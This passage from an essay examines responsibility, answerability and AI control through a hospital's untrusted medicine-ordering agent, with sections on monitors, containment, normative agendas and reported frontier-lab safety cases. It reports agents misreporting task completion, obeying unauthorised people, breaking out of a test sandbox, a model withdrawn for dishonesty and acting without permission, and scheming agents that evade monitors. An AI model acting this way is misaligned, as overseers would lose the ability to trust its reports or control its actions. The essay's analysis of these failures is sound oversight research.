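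This account suits AI control well, because an operator can reduce a risk without knowing the model's motivations, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list safety engineering among the ways to close a control gap. If the hospital's claim holds and 1 in 1,000 is an acceptable probability, the hospital has arguably closed the gap for serious injuries. The agent that ignores the doctors' letter may still leave a gap if the distress it causes is more than patients should have to risk.

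However, even a risk that everyone considers acceptable will occasionally injure a patient, who will still want an explanation. Finding the right person to give it may be a separate problem. If several companies handled an order and none kept proper records, someone may well be responsible, but the patient can't find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

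### An account without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, separates the duty to give an account from blame. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm if others may legitimately demand her reasons. This answerability is strict in the same sense as offences for which a court can convict without proof of intention, recklessness or negligence. It applies even if she did everything right, as long as preventing that type of harm was part of her role.

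A person who answers for what happened may still avoid blame. She can justify it by showing that it was not wrong, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but showing that blaming her would be unfair. For example, the chief pharmacist could justify running out of a drug if the hospital had sent its stock to treat the victims of a train crash, but she could only excuse it if a supplier had forged delivery records. She might also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the order didn't cause it. If none of these replies is true, she owes the patient an acknowledgement or an apology.

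The people whose interests the role protects, such as patients and those who care for them, have the right to demand an answer. According to Baum and colleagues, they keep this right even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. The chief pharmacist therefore cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that the model is a black box.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that a person is answerable only for what reflects her own judgement. If she could not have foreseen the harm, she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it and has nothing to revise afterwards. Kiener replies that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. This seems right when a familiar type of harm has an unexpected cause, such as a wrong dose caused by a new kind of software fault. It would be much less convincing for a type of harm that nobody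 ever had reason to guard against. Baum and colleagues limit strict answerability to harms within the scope of a person's role.

Kiener's reply fits an untrusted model particularly well. The chief pharmacist may have no chance to notice that the agent has begun to act on a hidden goal, but she adopted a control protocol because the agent might have one, so we can ask her how she prepared for that possibility.

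### One harmful order in four situations

Baum and colleagues distinguish four situations in which an agent causes harm. Their account deals with a single person as principal, so suppose the chief pharmacist alone decides how the hospital uses its agent. The agent orders a liquid painkiller at ten times the usual strength. The monitor doesn't flag it, a nurse gives the usual volume, and the patient is seriously injured.

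In one version, the chief pharmacist gave clear instructions and regularly reviewed the orders, and a red team had tested the safeguards. But that morning the manufacturer had started selling the stronger liquid under the old product code, and every database still showed the old strength. The pharmacist is not to blame, but she must still tell the patient what information the agent had, which precautions were in place and why they failed. Nobody would be responsible under a theory that requires fault or foresight, and strict answerability matters most in cases like this.

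Now suppose that two other wards had reported the same mistake the week before and she had not read their reports, or that she had never told the agent which strength the ward used. Baum and colleagues treat both as ordinary negligence, so she is open to blame unless she has an excuse. She might have one if her managers had given her only twenty minutes a week to check thousands of orders, but then the managers would have to answer for that.

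The fault may also lie in the technology. If her instructions named the right strength and the developer's software dropped that line before it reached the agent, the developer has to answer for the error. The same is true if the agent received the line and ignored it, which presumably includes the case of a scheming agent. But the hospital classed the model as untrusted, so it should have expected that the model might disobey an instruction. The chief pharmacist still has to explain why she thought the safeguards would stop such an order and why they did not.

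Baum and colleagues allow for this overlap. They say that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's, so the developer and the chief pharmacist can each owe the patient a full account. Someone still has to decide whom the patient should ask first. Their theory leaves it to the law to decide who pays compensation.

In the last version, a supplier's sales agent suggested the stronger liquid as a substitute, and the hospital's agent accepted. Each agent may have followed its own instructions, and the harm may have come only from the exchange between them. Or the chief pharmacists of three hospitals may have written the agent's instructions together, each assuming that another had checked the strengths. Baum and colleagues leave such cases out of their account, saying that a separate theory is needed when responsibility is spread over several agents or principals, or when the principal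 is an institution. A hospital with only one agent can face the same problem if its board approved the budget, a committee wrote the instructions and the IT department set the permissions.

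## What to add when containment is not enough

The hospital's managers now know that their agent is very unlikely to kill anyone, and that it ignores what the doctors say about the tablets. They have five options and can combine most of them.

They could tighten the limits, for example by forbidding the agent to replace one product with another. This would work whatever the agent's motivations, and testers could check it in an afternoon. But when a manufacturer ran out of the usual product, the agent would have to leave the shelf empty.

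They could also send every change of product to a pharmacist. The agent makes about one a week, so this would add about 26 reviews over six months. It is hard to think of a better fix for the fault the testers found, but it may not help with the next one. Suppose the agent saves on delivery charges by ordering a ward's medicines once a week, so that a patient who starts a new drug on Tuesday waits until Monday for it. Because no product has changed, no pharmacist would review the order.

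A third option is to write down beforehand the reasons that should guide the ordering, so that the agent and its reviewers can both use them. This takes doctors and pharmacists a lot of time. The hospital could instead ask the developer to try to improve the model's motivations, or look for a model with a better record of acting on such reasons. An agent that aimed to order suitable medicines might notice problems that nobody had listed, but the hospital would have only weak evidence that it had such an agent.

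Finally, the managers could stop using the agent. The pharmacists would then have to place 200 orders a day again, and a busy human buyer can ignore a doctor's letter too. The managers should therefore compare how well the agent orders with how well the pharmacists did before.

### Writing the reasons down

Baum and colleagues develop the third option in detail. Before an agent starts work, its principal draws up what they call a normative agenda, a written statement of the conditions under which she hands over the work. It has to be in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later inspect, defend and revise. It contains four kinds of content:

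- purposes, meaning what the agent should pursue and which aim comes first when two conflict;
- authorisation boundaries, meaning which actions, tools, data and outside parties the agent may use;
- considerations, meaning the values, duties and norms that should guide a choice when the rules do not settle it;
- escalation triggers, meaning the conditions under which the agent must ask a person or hand back control.

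Their secretary agent, which had sensible reasons for its refusals but turned away mostly students, needs all four. A purpose such as "keep my diary manageable" would allow every one of those refusals. A boundary that forbade the agent to turn students away would be too strict, since some of their requests can wait. The research-group leader has to record, as a consideration, that supervision is one of her main duties, even when the request comes late. She could add a trigger that makes the agent ask her before it turns away a fourth student in a week. Baum and colleagues list such drift over many actions as a trigger, along with uncertainty, novelty and high stakes.

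Her roles already supply much of this, but they can conflict. A student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. Her own view of confidentiality may also be stricter than her institution's. She then has to choose which standard the agent applies, and she may not notice the choice until she sees what the agent has done.

Most entries will also have exceptions that nobody foresaw. The agent may normally turn down journalists who write unprompted, but not one who turns out to be her long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues think a longer rule at the start would not have solved this, since the next case would bring a new exception. They therefore ask for an agenda that people can correct rather than a complete one.

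### Specifying, running and inspecting

Correction happens in a cycle. The principal specifies the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated cases, and the agent runs under it. The principal then reviews what the agent did over many actions and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more detailed and better tested.

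Inspection can reveal commitments the principal never wrote down. For example, reviewing the week's refusals may remind her how much supervision matters to her. It can also reveal cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she had never ranked. She may find that she has a clear view about them, or that she doesn't know. Inspection also gives other people a chance to object. Some of this can happen during a working session, if the agent flags a doubtful action before taking it, but patterns may become visible only after months. When the principal changes jobs, she may have to rewrite the whole agenda.

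The cycle works only if the agenda is articulable, meaning that the system can represent reasons and their exceptions instead of reducing them to a list of rules. It should also be possible to mark a question as undecided, so that nobody mistakes a guess for a considered view.

People must be able to inspect the agent's conduct. The system has to keep enough records to relate each action to the agenda, and it has to show patterns across many actions. A person must also be able to understand this information, so a million correct justifications that only a machine can read would not be enough.

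The principal must also be able to change the agenda. She should be able to change a single consideration without waiting for the developer to retrain the model, and the change must reliably reach the agent. If she inspects the orders every month but a change takes three months to take effect, her next three inspections will cover orders produced under the old agenda.

### A short agenda for the hospital

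The hospital's chief pharmacist, acting as principal, could begin with something like this.

| Content | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep every patient supplied with a medicine that suits them. Save money where products suit the patient equally well. If the two conflict, the first matters more. |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may choose among approved products and suppliers. It may not decide which patients go without. |
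| Considerations | Frequent doses may frighten patients with dementia. A doctor's knowledge of a patient outweighs the ward's past use. Undecided: how much extra to pay for comfort alone. |
| Escalation triggers | A ward would receive a product for the first time. A doctor or nurse has objected in writing. Refused doses on a ward rise by a tenth in a month. |

The entry about dementia covers patients rather than a ward, so it still applies when one of them breaks a hip and moves to surgery. But the surgical ward's request has to mention the dementia, and it currently gives only a drug's name and the number of doses. Writing the agenda therefore shows the chief pharmacist that she has to change the request form as well as the agent's instructions.

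The trigger about refused doses can catch problems she has not thought of. If patients refused 50 doses in March and 60 in April, the agent must stop changing products on that ward until someone finds out why. The cause might be the tablets, their taste, or a new nurse's manner. But the trigger depends on nurses recording refusals, and some wards may not do so.

### Making the agent follow it

An agenda is only a statement of intent unless something makes it affect the agent. Baum and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism that can do this, and they want operators to use all three together.

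Alignment shapes the model's own dispositions so that it responds to the reasons in the agenda. Internal containment places barriers inside the agent's decision process that hold whatever its dispositions are, such as a check it must pass before using a tool. Baum and colleagues cite a design by Jahn and others in which one module determines which types of action are permissible, a second searches for the best action among them, and a guard blocks everything else. In the hospital, the first module could exclude unsuitable tablets, and the second could then look for the lowest price without being able to sacrifice suitability. External containment surrounds the agent with limits on its network access, monitors that sound an alarm, and arrangements for handing a case to a person. The hospital's original protocol is almost entirely external containment.

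One could argue that outside safeguards cannot enforce open-ended reasons, so the agent's dispositions must matter after all. An outside safeguard compares an action with a rule, a list or a score, and no list contains every way in which a medicine can fail to suit a patient. The problem may be the number of doses this month and a bottle that someone with arthritis cannot open the next. On this view, whatever recognises the new case has to respond to the reason itself, which is that the medicine should suit the patient.

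The conclusion does not quite follow, because something other than the agent could do the recognising. The hospital could give the agenda to its trusted monitoring model and ask it whether each order suits the patients. The agent's dispositions would then matter less, but the monitor would need both the disposition and the ability to apply the agenda. Tests by Kilov and others, cited by Baum and colleagues, give some reason to doubt its ability. Language models in those tests did well on neatly packaged ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from cluttered material. A ward's records are cluttered, and the monitor is usually a weaker model than the agent.

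The monitor would also have to do more than refuse. If it blocks the four-a-day tablets, the agent may propose another poor choice, and the patients still have nothing. The monitor could pick a suitable product from the catalogue itself, but then it would be doing the agent's job, and the hospital would have to rely on the monitor's dispositions instead. So the narrower claim seems right: some part of the arrangement, whether a person or a model, has to care about the open-ended reasons or behave as if it did. The agent's own dispositions matter when no other part can both notice the problem and fix it within the hospital's means.

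### The case against relying on dispositions

A defender of AI control could object that this gives up what made the approach attractive, which is that its safety claim holds for every motivation the model might have. Once patients' safety depends on the agent responding to an agenda, the claim holds only for some motivations, and the hospital needs evidence about the model's motivations, which it had been trying to do without. Carlsmith adds that this evidence becomes harder to get as models improve, because a growing number of ordinary situations include dangerous options, leaving fewer in which a tester can safely watch the model choose. There is also a practical danger that after a year of considerate orders, managers may start to question the need to employ so many pharmacists.

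The objection is decisive against using good dispositions as a reason to weaken the safeguards against H, but it has much less force against relying on them for everything that H leaves out. Carlsmith is worried about choices where the first mistake may be final. If the agent buys tablets that frighten patients, the nurses can see this within days and the hospital can go back to the old ones. The testers can watch the agent make the choices that matter in the real deployment and correct it when it goes wrong. A scheming agent might still behave well only for as long as it suited it, but when it stopped, the containment would limit the damage to things like discomfort and wasted money. The chief pharmacist can therefore count on the agent's good behaviour for patients' comfort, but she must not count on it at all when she works out the risk of serious harm.

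The two tasks are also hard for different reasons. Carlsmith breaks the control of motivations into four steps: getting a model to follow instructions where testing is safe, stopping it from faking good behaviour there, ensuring it follows instructions where a failure would be dangerous, and writing instructions that rule out rogue behaviour. He is fairly optimistic about the last step, since sabotage plainly violates almost any reasonable instruction. In the hospital's case the last step is the difficult one, because it takes a cycle of inspection to find out what "suitable" means.

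Safety arguments based on alignment also need limits on what the model can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model is safe because of a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. The developer would have to show that training had come close to a stable outcome, that the model then makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, and that this share will not rise during deployment. They would also have to show that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. For the hospital, an error rate of 1% would mean 360 wrong orders in six months. This might be tolerable if they were all for painkillers that come in an awkward form, but not if any could be for concentrated potassium. Only containment restricts the errors to the harmless kind.

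### How developers combine the two

Some developers have begun to make safety arguments that draw on both. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that sets out the reasoning and evidence for treating a system as safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used such reports.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

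The company said any such run of a frontier model should continue only with structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For alignment training, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. For containment, developers should have models from the training run attack the systems that contain them, and should keep records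 of agents' actions that nobody can alter. For monitoring, an urgent alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, that any one of them should be able to veto the training run, and that the managers in charge of the training should be held accountable for the case in their performance reviews. This would help meet the tracing condition, provided the reviewers understand what they sign.

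The September guidelines left out deployment, but OpenAI has since partly filled that gap. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that since November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company relies heavily on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and gives frontier models no live internet access at that stage. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains wider access in deployment.

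That order makes practical sense, because an agent that cannot reach anything is of little use to a customer. But it also means that safety depends more on the model's dispositions as the model gets more opportunities to do harm, which AI control was meant to avoid. OpenAI argues that safety should not depend on any single layer. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough.

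These are mostly a company's descriptions of its own practice, and outsiders have only started to check them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent evaluators will get access to OpenAI's models and internal systems. One, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring separately. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether the safeguards would detect it. Keeping those questions separate is sensible because a good result on one doesn't settle the other. The article also reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, had already warned that capabilities had advanced faster than several of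 the practices used to oversee frontier systems.

Even a perfect safety case of this kind might not help the patients with dementia. In these documents, alignment means that a model acts as its developers and users intend, and the agent kept costs down as the hospital's managers had told it to.

### Whose reasons the system should follow

A well-contained agent can faithfully serve a bad controller, as the commander with the unlawful weapon showed. An agenda does not prevent this, because the chief pharmacist could write one that puts savings first everywhere, and the agent could follow it exactly.

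Baum and colleagues respond that the agenda must be contestable, because careful people will disagree about it and the principal may have weighed something wrongly. Others must be able to challenge what the agent does in terms the principal can answer. They compare this with work by Gabriel and Keeling, who want the principles for AI systems to come from fair processes that meet a standard of public justification.

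To contest a decision, people need more than readable records. They need standing, which means that the institution recognises their right to object, and the resources to use that right. On the dementia ward, the patients cannot read a log of orders, and many could not say what is wrong with the tablets. A relative or an advocate would have to speak for them, someone would have to explain the records to that person in plain language, and the chief pharmacist would have to reply by a fixed date. If she rejects the objection, it should go to somebody who is not responsible for the medicines budget, because otherwise the patients could complain but would have no way to challenge her decision.

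Baum and colleagues admit that their account assumes these conditions and cannot bring them about. They also point out that the principal may not be free to write what she thinks right, because an employer, a funder or a regulator has already decided part of it. If the board has fixed the medicines budget, an advocate who persuades the chief pharmacist still cannot change it. The right to contest a decision therefore has to extend to whoever made it. A hospital cannot be relied on to grant such a right against itself, so regulators or courts may have to.

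Developers now raise a similar question about AI as a whole. OpenAI has said that whether to let AI systems improve themselves without people must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding, in a statement reported on 1 December by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They say that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. But they do not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, so for now their statement gives nobody standing to contest anything.

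### Suspicion and the model's own interests

The people a deployment affects might one day include the model. Carlsmith notes in passing that AI systems may warrant a kind of moral concern that should limit the experiments people run on them. If a model has interests that count morally, permanent suspicion could wrong it, because it would work under constant watch, face staged temptations, and never be able to earn trust. Containment need not be an accusation, since operators use it because they do not know the model's motivations, much as a bank can require a second signature without insulting the clerk. But the clerk can resign, and her colleagues come to know her over the years. A better reply is that suspicion need not be permanent. Operators could commit to relaxing particular limits when they get better evidence about a model's motivations, and actively look for that evidence. Containment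 also may not be the worse treatment, since alignment training changes the model's aims and a monitor does not, and someone who takes the model's interests seriously may find that change more troubling. Nobody knows whether any present model has such interests. The possibility is a reason to avoid needless restrictions and deceptive tests, but it does not seem strong enough to justify exposing patients to an agent that nobody has grounds to trust.

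### When to wait

If a deployment cannot meet the three demands, Baum and colleagues conclude that the operator should defer it until it can, rather than lower the demands to fit the technology. They suspect that deployments today cannot meet them, and cite a red-team study by Shapira and others that documented eleven kinds of failure in working agents. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. Agents that misreport their work directly undermine inspection, because the principal would be reading a false record.

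The paper states that its conclusion depends on high-risk agents needing oversight in advance and on current systems being unable to support it. It leaves open whether going ahead anyway would breach the AI Act, since Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk. The hospital could likewise wait to let the agent order medicines and start it on bandages and printer paper, where a misjudged reason does little harm, while the chief pharmacist learns how to write and inspect an agenda.

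Philosophers have recommended deferral, and OpenAI has practiced it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's alignment, and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions, which is close to the cycle of inspection and revision. In September it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company withheld the model because of these faults of disposition instead of relying on customers to contain it.

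A hospital that goes ahead will soon have an agenda, inspection reports and a history of revisions, all of which will look like control. Baum and colleagues worry that people can turn the cycle into "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator and changes nothing about what the agent does. They think their demands make the pretence easier to recognise, because an agenda made of reasons reads differently from a checklist, and because the principal has to answer for harm whether or not she kept up the paperwork. They do not claim that the demands prevent it. The chief pharmacist can at least check her own case by changing one consideration in the test copy of the system and seeing whether the next month's orders change.
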